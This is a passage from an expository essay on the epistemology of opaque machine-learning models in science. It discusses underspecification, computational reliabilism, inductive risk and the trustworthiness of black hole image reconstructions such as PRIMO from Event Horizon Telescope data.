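| Algorithm (Creel) | The training rule, which changes the adjustable values to reduce errors | The learned rule, such as whether it depends on spiral arms or on blue light |
| Code (Creel) | Every line of the program and every adjustable value | How the values work together to produce the answer "spiral" |
| Run (Creel) | The image file, software version and processor used | Any fault that left no record, such as a wrongly scaled image |
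| How it learned (Boge) | The training images and each change to the values | Why training ended with this rule and not another that scores equally well |
| What it learned (Boge) | Its answers for the galaxies in the test | Which properties of a galaxy those answers depend on |

Spiral arms and blue light usually occur together, so networks that have learned different rules can do equally well on a test. Most spirals are still forming stars, and the hottest young stars are blue, whereas most smooth galaxies contain mainly old, red stars. Suppose a held-out test contains 500 spirals, of which 450 are blue, and 500 smooth galaxies, of which 450 are red. A network that used only colour would classify 900 of the 1,000 correctly. A network that used only the arms, and misclassified 10% of the galaxies of each shape and colour, would also get 900 right. The difference between the rules matters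 for red spirals, because the colour network would misclassify all 50 of them and the arms network only five.

Duede calls this problem underspecification, meaning that training can produce many models that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. A complete record of the training might help explain why the astronomer ended up with the colour network, but it would not by itself reveal that the network used colour. Somebody could also discover that it used colour without knowing why training had led to that rule.

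### Why publishing the code and weights is not enough

The astronomer could publish the program and all 20 million values, known as weights. Anybody could then work out the network's answer for any image. Duede accepts that deep learning models are fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But the published files lack a translation of the weights into statements about galaxies.

A very small network shows why reading the weights is hard. Let c measure how blue a galaxy is and a how clearly its arms show. One unit of the network computes c + a and another computes c − a, so each unit responds to colour. If the output is the first minus the second, then

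(c + a) − (c − a) = 2a,

and colour has no effect on the answer. If the output is their sum, it is 2c, and the arms have no effect. Inspecting either unit alone would therefore be misleading. Anyone can do the algebra for two units, but a real network has millions of weights, and it applies a bend or cut-off to the numbers at each layer, so that the terms no longer cancel neatly. Ratti, following Humphreys, describes such a representation as distributed, because many units take part in representing one feature and each unit takes part in representing many. Some of the features may not correspond to anything that astronomers have a word for.

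Publishing a model removes secrecy, which is a separate obstacle from opacity. The main benefit is that more people can test the model. Other astronomers can run the network on their own red spirals and find the fault, even if none of them can interpret the weights.

### Does opacity hide where a model will fail?

The argument that opacity weakens justification starts from three premises. First, to rely on a model's answer about a galaxy, an astronomer needs a reason to think that the model works for galaxies of that kind. Second, a test provides this reason only for galaxies from the population it sampled. Third, for any other galaxy, the astronomer must know what the model's answer depends on and whether that is still a good guide. Opacity hides what the answer depends on, so the conclusion is that the astronomer has no good reason to rely on the answer for a galaxy outside the tested population.

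Statistics supports the second premise. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if the test galaxies are a random sample and nobody used them to choose the model, the success rate in the test will probably be close to the true rate in the population they came from. For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is about one percentage point. This guarantee weakens if the astronomer tries several models on the test set and keeps the best, and it does not apply to galaxies from a different population. Duede adds that in some kinds of data extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test may include too few of them.

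The third premise is appealing because of cases like one that Grote and colleagues describe, where a classifier told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Anyone who knew this could predict that it would fail on a husky in the snow. Creel gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. It detects about 600 million collisions a second, and its software keeps only about 100 of them. Physicists there have considered using deep learning to choose which to keep. If the network discarded the traces of an unknown particle, nobody could go back and look for them, and some physicists called this prospect "a nightmare".

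The third premise is too strong. An astronomer can test the galaxy classifier on red spirals, or recolour the images of blue spirals and see whether its classifications change, without looking at the model's weights. Knowing the learned rule is also not enough to predict where it will fail. Someone who knew that the classifier used colour would still need to know that the expansion of the universe makes distant galaxies look redder. Opacity removes one way of predicting a model's failures, and this matters most when nobody has thought of the right test or the objects needed for it are unavailable.

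### Is a reliable process enough?

Computational reliabilism rejects the third premise. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for simulations in 2018, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. Computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and they are surely justified in believing that the friend has arrived.

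Durán argues that an output is worthy of belief if it comes from a reliable system, and that a system is reliable if it would give correct results most of the time across an appropriate range of cases. People can find evidence of reliability without examining the algorithm's inner steps, so they can be justified in believing the output of an opaque model.

According to Grote and colleagues' summary, the 2018 version listed four sources of such evidence: checks on the program and its results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts the evidence into three types of reliability indicator.

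| Type of indicator | What Durán includes | What it might mean for the galaxy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error handling, data quality, benchmarks, tolerance of changed conditions | A good held-out score, and stable answers when the images are made fainter |
| Scientific practice with computers | Use of accepted theories and concepts, expert choices of data and settings | Categories that match what astronomers know about galaxies, and labels that experts have checked |
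| Social assessment | Debate, replication, agreement with established results | Other teams repeat the work and compare it with older catalogues |

Durán thinks accuracy is not enough, and gives a notorious example. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes, or were wanted for them, from people who were neither. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come just from memorising photographs. Durán replies that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that nothing known about it supports reading it from a face. The network had only the first type of indicator, so even someone who could see all its inner steps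 would lack a reason to believe its verdicts.

No single indicator is decisive, and Durán offers no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict. That may be unavoidable, since scientists have no such rule for other evidence either. The phrase "an appropriate range of cases" raises more serious difficulties.

### A success rate for which galaxies?

In the test above, the colour network was right about 90% of all galaxies and 90% of spirals, but 0% of red spirals. A red spiral belongs to all three classes, so the theory needs a rule for choosing which rate applies. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for every form of reliabilism.

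An astronomer would naturally choose the narrowest class, but narrower classes have fewer labels. The arms network was right about 45 of 50 red spirals, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. If only five of those were also faint and distant, and the network was right about all five, the true error rate for such galaxies could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman that a process need only be reliable for cases similar to the one in question, as long as the range of cases is wide enough to show that its success is not due to luck. This helps only if people know what kind of similarity to use. A red spiral resembles blue spirals in shape and smooth red galaxies in colour. Shape is what matters for the arms network, and colour for the colour network. So to choose the right range, an astronomer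 needs to know something about what the network has learned, and computational reliabilism was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Durán could reply that experiments such as recolouring the images provide this knowledge without opening the model. They do if somebody already suspects that the network uses colour, but if it relied on a pattern in the noise that no one had thought of, the astronomer wouldn't know what to change in the images. This objection doesn't refute Durán's theory, but people who apply the theory will sometimes need to know part of what the model has learned.

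### Objects unlike any that anyone has tested

Durán acknowledges that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. People discovered this because they could compare the program with doctors.

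There may be no reliable labels for the most distant galaxies. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to succeed, including in cases that haven't come up yet. Past successes can establish such a tendency only if there is some reason to think that the new cases are like the old ones. Astronomers can supply part of that reason by altering images of nearby galaxies to look as they would from far away, making them smaller, fainter and redder, and testing the network on those. Physicists understand these changes well, so the test is a good guide to the effects of distance. However, many galaxies were clumpier and less regular billions of years ago, and the altered images don't reproduce those differences. Judging the network's reliability on such galaxies would also require evidence about how galaxies have changed.

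A high success rate can also hide rare but important mistakes, an objection that Humphreys raised and Durán acknowledges. A network could make no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen galaxies and still have a true error rate of 0.1%, which would mean 900,000 errors among Euclid's 900 million galaxies. If an astronomer is searching for a few hundred very unusual objects, the network could get every one wrong and still count as extremely reliable.

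A different criticism, from Grote and colleagues, is that a history of successful use and the approval of experts are good evidence only in a field that already has sound standards for using such models, and machine learning is disrupting those standards. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is supposed to provide. The criticism is weaker for galaxy types, which astronomers classified by eye for decades before using networks, than for quantities that only networks have estimated. If experts approve of a model merely because other experts use it, their approval is not further evidence that the model is reliable.

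### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope. People trust a microscope because of the optical laws behind its design, the skill of its user and a community that can judge what the user reports. Duede argues that trust in deep learning can't have the same basis as trust in an instrument or an expert.

Duede divides instruments into two groups. Those in the first rely on a physical process that guarantees the reading under the right conditions, even if the user does not understand it. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation passing through a gas sets off an electrical discharge. Similarly, Galileo improved his telescopes although nobody at the time could fully explain how lenses bend light. Instruments in the second group, which includes simulations, carry out a procedure, and people trust them because they know which principles the procedure uses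 and when those principles apply. A neural network fits neither group. Its answer depends on a learned mathematical function, not on a physical process that ties the answer to the galaxy being studied, and nobody knows what principles the function follows.

A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still believe the theorem on the word of a respected mathematician. This trust in an expert is reasonable only because the mathematician has a proof that other mathematicians can examine. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them, so trust in the network would not rest on anyone having checked the evidence.

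Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the models themselves, not that such trust is unjustified. Grote and colleagues object that Duede doesn't explain what that justification would involve, beyond developing better tools for interpreting models.

The argument about instruments, like the earlier contrast between a network and a camera chip, is strongest for unfamiliar objects. For familiar ones, Duede allows that accuracy is often enough in tasks such as identifying galaxies. Under the argument about experts, networks would have to meet a stricter standard than astronomers apply to people. A volunteer who sees faint spiral arms in a blurred image may not be able to say how, so astronomers compare the answers of many volunteers. They could compare networks too, but networks trained on the same labels are likely to share mistakes.

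### Sullivan on the link between model and world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Understanding requires more than justified belief. For example, an astronomer may have excellent reason to believe that a galaxy is a spiral without knowing why it has arms.

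Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and it did better than dermatologists. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers presented it as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. Doctors already had strong evidence that a mole's appearance is connected to cancer, so the first network can add to what they understand. The supposed connection between facial structure and orientation is scientifically controversial, so the second network explains little. Because the networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan attributes the difference to the missing evidence rather than to opacity.

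Astronomy has similar pairs. A network that identifies spiral galaxies from images is opaque, but the link between image and label is not in doubt, because astronomers define spirals by their appearance. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks, also opaque, to estimate the density of the universe from one galaxy. The link between the galaxy and that density depends on simulations that disagree with each other, and making the networks easier to interpret would not show which simulation is right.

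Sullivan's comparison shows that opacity is not the only obstacle, but the face network illustrates why opacity still matters. When its makers examined which parts of the photographs affected its answers, they found that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, so evidence about facial bones would have supported the wrong link. Researchers must know which property of the object a model is using before they can reduce link uncertainty, and this requires some knowledge of what the model has learned. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* adds that scientists normally transfer their understanding of a model to the thing it represents, and that it is hard to see how they could do this with a model nobody understands.

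How much this worry matters depends on the goal. In Ratti's example from cancer research, opaque models can sort tumours into types that doctors then compare with clinical and laboratory measurements, but the models do not reveal the chain of causes that produces a tumour. Similarly, a network in astronomy can produce a good list of spiral galaxies without helping anyone understand why spiral arms form.

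### How the cost of a mistake changes the evidence needed

Sullivan also argues that the stakes affect how much evidence and transparency a model needs. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and many hold that the harm from each mistake should influence how much evidence people demand.

Suppose a network gives a well-calibrated probability p that a new point of light is an exploding star. Checking it takes one hour of telescope time, and an astronomer considers missing a real explosion as bad as wasting 99 hours. The check is worthwhile if 99p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1%. Now suppose the astronomer is deciding whether to announce a discovery, and a false announcement would be 99 times as bad as failing to announce a real explosion. The announcement is justified only if p is above 99%. An output of 30% would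 therefore justify the check but not the announcement.

Sullivan concludes that when an opaque model's mistakes would do more harm, researchers need stronger outside evidence for the link between the model and the world, and more detailed and reliable information about how the model reaches its answers. The face network needs more of both than the melanoma network, because a false theory about faces and sexual orientation could encourage discrimination.

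Higher stakes are a convincing reason to seek stronger outside evidence, but whether they also call for more transparency depends on how well transparency works. Sullivan notes that post-hoc explanations can mislead, for instance when they highlight the same parts of an image for two different answers. If 1,000 new labels would reveal more errors than an explanation of the model, higher stakes are a reason to collect the labels. Sullivan limits the claim to explaining and understanding phenomena, where counting errors is not enough, and leaves open whether simply using a model may sometimes require less transparency.

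Doboszewski and Elder, who set out their own conditions for trusting opaque methods in black hole imaging, describe astronomy as socially low-stakes, since a biased estimate of a black hole's spin is unlikely to harm anyone. The search for asteroids that might hit the Earth is an exception. If a network's mistake could hide such an asteroid, astronomers should keep even low-scoring candidates and have people review them or check them with other telescopes. This would be safer than relying on an explanation of the low score.

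### When an opaque model only provides the idea

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea from what justifies it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody has to assess the dream if experiments confirm the idea. Duede applies this distinction to deep learning. Researchers can use an opaque model to find ideas worth pursuing, and if they then justify a finding with evidence that does not depend on the model, the model's opacity does not make the finding any less justified.

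One example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry, including the volume of the space around it, and by algebraic quantities, including a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds of description were connected but did not know how. In 2021 a team of mathematicians and AI researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, so a connection probably existed. The team then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it relates to the signature.

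Their first guess was wrong. They constructed unusual knots that violated it, revised it and proved that some constant c exists such that, for every knot K of the kind they studied (hyperbolic knots),

|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × volume(K) / r(K)³,

where r(K), the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The proof does not mention the network. Its 78% success rate is no part of the evidence for the theorem, and the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been right by luck.

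The team measured which quantities mattered without opening the model, by examining only the effect of the inputs, which they had chosen themselves. They could have found the same three quantities by training networks on different combinations of inputs, though this would have taken more computing.

A useful test of whether a result can be justified without opening the model is to set aside the network's output and see how much evidence remains. When a network finds an asteroid trail in a Hubble image and the trail matches a known orbit, nearly all the evidence remains.

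For a large catalogue, hardly any evidence about a particular galaxy would remain. Astronomers can't inspect 900 million galaxies, but they can inspect 1,000 chosen at random and measure how often the network is right. That check is independent of the network and supports claims about the network's average accuracy across the catalogue. But for any galaxy outside the sample, the reason to believe its entry is still the network's success rate. This is the kind of justification that computational reliabilism describes, and astronomers again have to decide which galaxies the rate applies to.

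Sometimes even the random sample is impossible. The gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way come with no labelled examples, and a second network used as a check would probably have learned from similar simulations. Duede accepts that opacity is "straightforwardly problematic" when a model's output is itself the claim and only examining the model's inner process could justify it. Treating the output as a suggestion does not solve the problem, because nobody has yet done the work needed to confirm it. A network that attributed the gamma rays to pulsars could give radio astronomers a good reason to search for pulsars there. Until they found some, the case for pulsars would be only as good as the simulations and other evidence behind it.

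## Black hole images as a test of when to trust an opaque method

Nobody can compare an image of a black hole with the real thing, so astronomers need other reasons to trust it. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories on several continents, has imaged two black holes, M87* at the centre of the galaxy M87 and Sagittarius A* at the centre of the Milky Way. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the collaboration had not used machine learning in its official imaging papers by July 2026. However, researchers affiliated with it have applied machine learning to the same data, so their results can be compared with those of older methods.

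### Why the data fit many images

A single radio dish would have to be about as wide as the Earth to see such fine detail. The network instead combines the signals of pairs of distant telescopes. Each pair measures one value of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions:

V(u,v) = ∫∫ I(x,y) e^(−2πi(xu + yv)) dx dy.

Here I is the brightness at each point, and u and v give the separation of the two telescopes in wavelengths, as seen from the black hole. The farther apart the telescopes are, the finer the features they measure.

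If astronomers knew V at every u and v, they could calculate the image exactly. But when the network observed M87* in April 2017, it had telescopes at only five places, which form ten pairs. As the Earth turned, each pair measured V along a short arc, with wide gaps between the arcs. The weather and equipment at each site also shift the phase of the waves by an unknown amount. Astronomers can remove these shifts by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes, because the errors e₁ − e₂, e₂ − e₃ and e₃ − e₁ sum to zero. This leaves less information, since ten phases yield only six independent sums.

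Infinitely many images would fit such measurements, as Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) point out in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*. To choose one, an algorithm must assume something about which images are likely. The traditional CLEAN method builds the image from points of light. Regularised maximum likelihood looks for an image that fits the data and also has some general property, such as being smooth or compact.

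### How the collaboration came to trust the ring

The collaboration first divided its imaging experts into four teams and forbade the teams to discuss their results with each other. Two teams used regularised maximum likelihood and two mainly used CLEAN, according to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019). All four produced a ring that was brighter in the south, with a diameter of about 38 to 44 microarcseconds (*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019)). The collaboration then tested its algorithms on synthetic data from known images and chose the settings that did best.

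Philosophers use the term "robustness" for this kind of agreement between independent methods or lines of evidence. Such agreement is good evidence against a mistake by one team or a quirk of one algorithm, though any error in the data would have affected all four teams' results. Checking for robustness also led the collaboration to treat bright spots on the ring as artefacts, because the spots moved when the astronomers changed the method or its settings.

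The evidence is weaker for Sagittarius A*, whose appearance changes within an hour, while the telescopes are still observing. The teams working on it were not comfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers let each submit three (*First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III*, 2023). The collaboration later sorted many possible images into four groups, three with a ring and one without.

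Feng and colleagues tested the M87* ring in another way, by keeping the algorithm fixed and changing its assumptions. They trained neural networks on four sets of images: everyday objects such as cars and dogs, celebrity faces, and two kinds of black hole simulation. Each network supplied a prior over possible images, which the algorithm combined with the 2017 data. Every prior led to a ring on all four days of observation. With the prior based on faces, the algorithm reconstructed the ring as something like an eye. All four priors did favour a compact central object, but two contained no information about black holes. A faint patch south-west of the ring, by contrast, varied in brightness with the prior.

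The same paper shows how badly a strong assumption can mislead. The team tried to reconstruct an image of two separate blobs of light from simulated observations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the everyday-object prior scored 0.94, while a prior trained on detailed black hole simulations scored only 0.49 because it favoured a thin ring. Both reconstructions fitted the simulated telescope data about equally well, so an astronomer who checked only the fit could not have told that one image was wrong.

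### How PRIMO makes a sharper image

PRIMO (principal-component interferometric modelling) makes a strong assumption of this kind. In *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) started with two simulations of hot, magnetised plasma falling towards a black hole, one with a strong, orderly magnetic field and one with a weaker field. They calculated how each would look with each combination of five densities and three electron temperature settings. That made 30 runs of 1,024 snapshots each, or 30,720 images.

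The team blurred the snapshots to remove detail much finer than the telescopes could detect, and scaled them to the same total brightness. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds a small set of patterns from which many images can be built. The first pattern looks like the average snapshot. Adding or subtracting the second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and the third and fourth make it lopsided. Twenty patterns account for 99% of the variation among the snapshots.

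To make an image from telescope data, PRIMO looks for the best mixture,

image = u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + … + a₂₀u₂₀,

where the u's are the patterns and the a's are adjustable amounts. It can also resize, rotate and flip the whole image. For each mixture, PRIMO calculates what the telescopes would have measured and compares this with what they did measure. The prior for each amount is centred on its average in the training images but is twice as wide as their spread, so that PRIMO can produce images unlike any single snapshot.

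*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the 2017 data and found a ring with a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds and a width of 9.6 ± 0.5 microarcseconds. The width is less than a quarter of the diameter, whereas earlier imaging had shown only that it was no more than about half. A narrower ring could eventually allow a more accurate estimate of the black hole's mass, because the edge of the black hole's shadow lies somewhere within the ring's width.

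### What comes from the telescope and what from the simulations

The estimate of the ring's diameter depends little on the simulations. The signal from a thin ring first falls to a minimum at a telescope separation that depends on the ring's size. For M87*, that separation is about 3.75 billion wavelengths, which gives a diameter of 42 microarcseconds without using PRIMO.

The width is harder to measure because it mainly affects separations above about 5 billion wavelengths, where the data are sparse. For a perfectly even ring with a bell-shaped profile, the signal at 5 billion wavelengths is 83% of that from an infinitely thin ring if the width is 9.6 microarcseconds, and 43% if it is 20. The data could easily distinguish these two cases, but a real ring has bright and faint parts, which also change the signal at that separation. PRIMO relies on the simulations to determine which combinations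 of width and unevenness are plausible, so its width estimate is partly a measurement and partly an inference from theory.

Detail finer than the telescopes can resolve depends on theory even more. Each of PRIMO's patterns contains both broad and fine structure in a fixed proportion. Suppose one pattern has a fine feature half as strong as its broad one. If the telescopes detect the broad feature with a strength of 10, PRIMO adds a fine one with a strength of 5. If the fine feature in the plasma around the black hole actually has a strength of 2, the image will be wrong, and no one will be able to detect the error from the data.

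In *Theoretical Foundation of Black Hole Image Reconstruction using PRIMO*, Psaltis, Özel and colleagues (2024) ask whether PRIMO finds only what it "already 'knew'" was there. Their main reply is that the data also constrain the values in most of the gaps between measurements, because the Fourier transform of a small object can't change quickly from one point to the next. For M87*, values within about 2 billion wavelengths of each other are strongly correlated, and most of the gaps are no bigger than this. The region out to 8 billion wavelengths contains roughly (8/2)² = 16 independent patches, so fitting about 20 patterns is reasonable.

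The same reasoning limits how sharp an image can be. Without relying heavily on prior assumptions, an algorithm can recover detail only out to the longest well-covered separation plus the correlation distance, here 8 + 2 = 10 billion wavelengths. The finest recoverable detail therefore shrinks from about 26 to about 21 microarcseconds. Psaltis and colleagues say that anything finer requires information the observations do not constrain. But the blurred training snapshots still contained some detail out to about 15 billion wavelengths, so PRIMO's sharpest image goes somewhat beyond its makers' own limit. Medeiros and colleagues also published a version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution.

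### Tests that varied the training data

All of PRIMO's training snapshots show a black hole spinning at 0.9 of the maximum rate. Medeiros and colleagues simulated observations of one spinning at 0.7, and PRIMO recovered the ring's size and width and an extended feature outside the ring. This is encouraging, but the test image came from the same kind of plasma simulation as the training set, and the simulated data did not include the telescopes' calibration errors.

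A harder test, which Psaltis and colleagues cite, trained the method on random blotches instead of simulations. The method could still reconstruct images of black holes, though it needed more patterns. A ring can therefore appear even if the training images contain none. For the real M87* data, Medeiros and colleagues also varied the number of patterns and the total brightness. The ring's size and width hardly changed, but a faint extension at the bottom appeared in only some of the images, and they concluded that the data can be explained without it.

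They also compared the prior and posterior for the amount of each pattern. For the broad patterns, the posterior was much narrower than the prior, so the telescope data had determined the amounts. For the finest patterns, the posterior was almost as wide as the prior, so the data had added little to the information from the simulations.

### When the simulations fail

Astronomers can identify a class of plasma simulations that reproduce the observed properties of M87*, but they have not managed this for Sagittarius A*. Doboszewski and Elder describe how the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration compared its simulations with eleven observational constraints. Five came from the telescope's own data, such as the apparent size of the source. Four came from other observations, such as its brightness at another wavelength, and two described how much the source varies over time.

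None of the standard simulations passed all eleven constraints. Without the two constraints on variability, two simulations passed the other nine in every version of the simulation software. The collaboration then tried less conventional models, including some with a tilted disc of gas and some in which winds from nearby stars feed the black hole. Six of these passed every constraint at first, but each failed at least one when run for longer.

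If each of the eleven tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct model, that model would fail at least one test 43% of the time. But nearly all the standard simulations failed to match how much the source's brightness varies, which suggests a common cause. The collaboration thought it "likely that the models are physically incomplete", but it could not rule out that one of the constraints was wrong or misapplied, or that the simulations predicted it poorly for numerical reasons.

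Doboszewski and Elder regard this as a troubling case of opacity, because nobody can trace which assumption makes a simulation succeed or fail. But opacity is only part of the problem. If a measurement was wrong, even a perfectly transparent simulation would fail, and following its every step would not reveal the bad measurement. Opacity still leaves astronomers with many more possible causes of failure to rule out.

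A method that learns from these simulations will also learn their faults. In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to estimate the properties of black holes from the 2017 data. They trained the networks on synthetic observations of simulated plasma around M87* and Sagittarius A*. For M87*, the best description was a black hole spinning at between 0.5 and 0.94 of the maximum rate, with gas orbiting opposite to the spin and a strong magnetic field holding back the flow. The estimates allow for known errors in the data and, according to the team, agree with observations at other wavelengths.

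The work on PRIMO gives a reason to be cautious about the spin. Its developers could train it on a single spin value because spin has little effect on how a simulated black hole looks. This helps in making images, but it means that an estimate of spin must depend on subtle features, which the simulations have to reproduce accurately. The networks may find useful information in the raw data that is hard to see in an image, but they learned from simulations how to interpret that information too.

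Doboszewski and Elder mention this project only as one example among many, but they criticise reliance on plasma simulations in general. The criticism is most serious for Sagittarius A*, where every available model is known to fail in some respect. Suppose the correct model would give the data a log-likelihood of about −10, but the only two candidates give −50 and −60. If both seemed equally probable beforehand, Bayes' theorem makes the better one e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other. A network that reproduced this posterior perfectly would give almost all the probability to a model that fits very badly, because its stated uncertainty covers only the choice between the two candidates.

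### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder propose that astronomers can rely on an opaque method under certain conditions. Its training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. They cite networks that learned from one set of simulated galaxies and failed on another as an example of what happens when the data are too narrow. Researchers must also keep track of biases that their choices may introduce, including while they use the method.

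These two requirements apply everywhere but are not enough by themselves. The method must also succeed in a domain that astronomers have already explored by other means, as the network that searched for asteroid trails in Hubble images did. If astronomers want to use it beyond that domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

| Condition | PRIMO's image of M87* | Repeated monitoring of M87* |
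|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | Many snapshots, but from only two plasma simulations and one spin | Must include ways in which the source might change |
| Tracking of bias | Good early tests, but a short record | Each new season adds comparisons |
| Tests in an explored domain | Passed at the telescope's normal resolution, impossible for finer detail | Possible while the resolution stays the same |
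| Agreement with independent methods | Hard to establish | Available whenever astronomers rerun an older method |

The last condition is hard for PRIMO to meet because the method builds on earlier results. Its developers chose it partly because other algorithms had already found a ring, and it uses the same data, so its ring is not an independent discovery. Doboszewski and Elder also object that the simulations assumed a mass that came partly from the 2019 image. This matters less than it seems because PRIMO can rescale the image over a wide range of masses. Its developers also varied the density of the plasma, which has nearly the same effect on the simulated light as changing the mass.

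Doboszewski and Elder think opaque methods are best used for monitoring. The telescopes already collect data faster than astronomers can analyse it. For example, images of M87* from observations in 2017, 2018 and 2021 appeared in 2019, 2024 and 2025. A planned extension of the telescope network would observe for about three months a year at first, and later all year round. A fast neural network could process these observations, and astronomers could check its results with CLEAN whenever they wished.

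Doboszewski and Elder recommend such checks when monitoring turns up a surprise. As with emulators, astronomers should also recheck some nights chosen at random, in case the network has smoothed away a real change. If the network is wrong on ten nights out of a hundred, a random sample of twenty has a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. For Sagittarius A*, astronomers should avoid training the network only on plasma simulations, since none of these simulations reproduces the source.

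### Is an explanation then unnecessary?

Doboszewski and Elder conclude, in line with computational reliabilism, that if the conditions hold, there is little reason to demand a method that people can interpret or explain. They add that the usual explanations of neural networks are suspect. These often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the network's answers, and they may describe only one way the network could have reached them.

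Their argument is convincing as long as the methods agree. If a network and CLEAN both show the same ring on a hundred nights, explaining the network's inner steps would add little. But suppose on the next night the network shows a gap in the ring and CLEAN does not. The comparison can't settle which is right, and it would help to know what in the data led the network to show the gap. Doboszewski and Elder accept that opacity can make errors harder to find and fix, and they make this complaint about the simulations of Sagittarius A*. An explanation may therefore be valuable when something goes wrong, even if it isn't needed to accept a result.

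PRIMO is also fairly easy to inspect. Astronomers can look at each of its twenty patterns and see which ones the data determined. They can do a similar check on an opaque method by changing its prior and seeing which parts of the image change, as Feng and colleagues did, but each new prior requires a new analysis.

### Methods that share simulations

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same fault could mislead all of them. Suppose that two methods each have a 5% chance of a fault of their own, and that the simulations used to train both have a 5% chance of a fault that misleads both. Each method is then wrong 9.8% of the time, and both are wrong 5.2% of the time. Agreement removes only about half the risk, and adding more methods trained on the same simulations could not bring it below 5%. If the two methods had the same individual error rates but no shared source of error,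 both would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Independence is therefore a matter of degree. CLEAN and regularised maximum likelihood share telescope data but make different assumptions about images. Doboszewski and Elder say that the images used to tune the regularised methods included plain discs and pairs of blobs as well as plasma simulations, and that none of these served as building blocks for the final image. PRIMO and a neural network that estimates spin would have much more in common if both learned from plasma simulations. The motions of stars around M87* provide a better check on its mass, because astronomers can measure them without simulating plasma. The resulting mass agrees with the one from the 2019 image, although a measurement based on the motion of gas does not.

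The conditions are strictest for something nobody has seen before. No explored domain contains it, and a training set of "physically reasonable" possibilities may leave it out. For example, a method trained on black hole simulations tended to turn the simulated pair of blobs into a ring. The prior based on everyday objects recovered the pair, so astronomers looking for surprises need some methods with weak assumptions, even if their images are less sharp. If several such methods found the same strange object, astronomers could believe in it under Doboszewski and Elder's conditions.

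If only one method finds a feature, astronomers should wait before accepting it. Doboszewski and Elder would treat detail beyond the telescope's resolution as an uncertain prediction about future observations. They cite a claim to have detected the photon ring, a thin circle of light bent around the black hole, in the Event Horizon Telescope's data, and say it was not reproducible. Waiting may, however, leave a real phenomenon unaccepted for years if only one method can detect it.

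PRIMO's narrow ring could be tested sooner. The collaboration plans to observe at 345 gigahertz instead of 230, which would extend the longest separation between telescopes from about 8 to about 12 billion wavelengths. Medeiros and colleagues could calculate in advance the signal their ring should produce at those separations. Although clumps of gas will have moved since 2017, the signal there should be much stronger if the ring is less than 10 microarcseconds wide than if it is 20.

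## What astronomers learn from a model that predicts well

Planetary orbits show the difference between predicting an event and explaining it. Kepler's laws describe a planet's elliptical path and how its speed changes along it, so an astronomer can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and predict its future ones. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipse as the result of a pull towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance.

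Understanding an explanation means more than being able to state it. Suppose a planet is in a circular orbit at distance r from a star of mass M, and the star suddenly throws off half its mass. Somebody who understands gravity can work out what happens next, which can't be predicted from the fitted ellipse alone. The planet's speed v satisfies v² = GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant, and a planet escapes if v² is at least 2GM/r. Halving M lowers the escape speed to exactly the planet's current speed, so the planet escapes.

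Ting and colleagues treat prediction, explanation and understanding as separate goals of science. They note that an idealised model can fail to predict real events but still help people understand the main causes. Training usually rewards only prediction, so researchers have looked inside trained networks for explanation and understanding.

### Which pixels affected the answer

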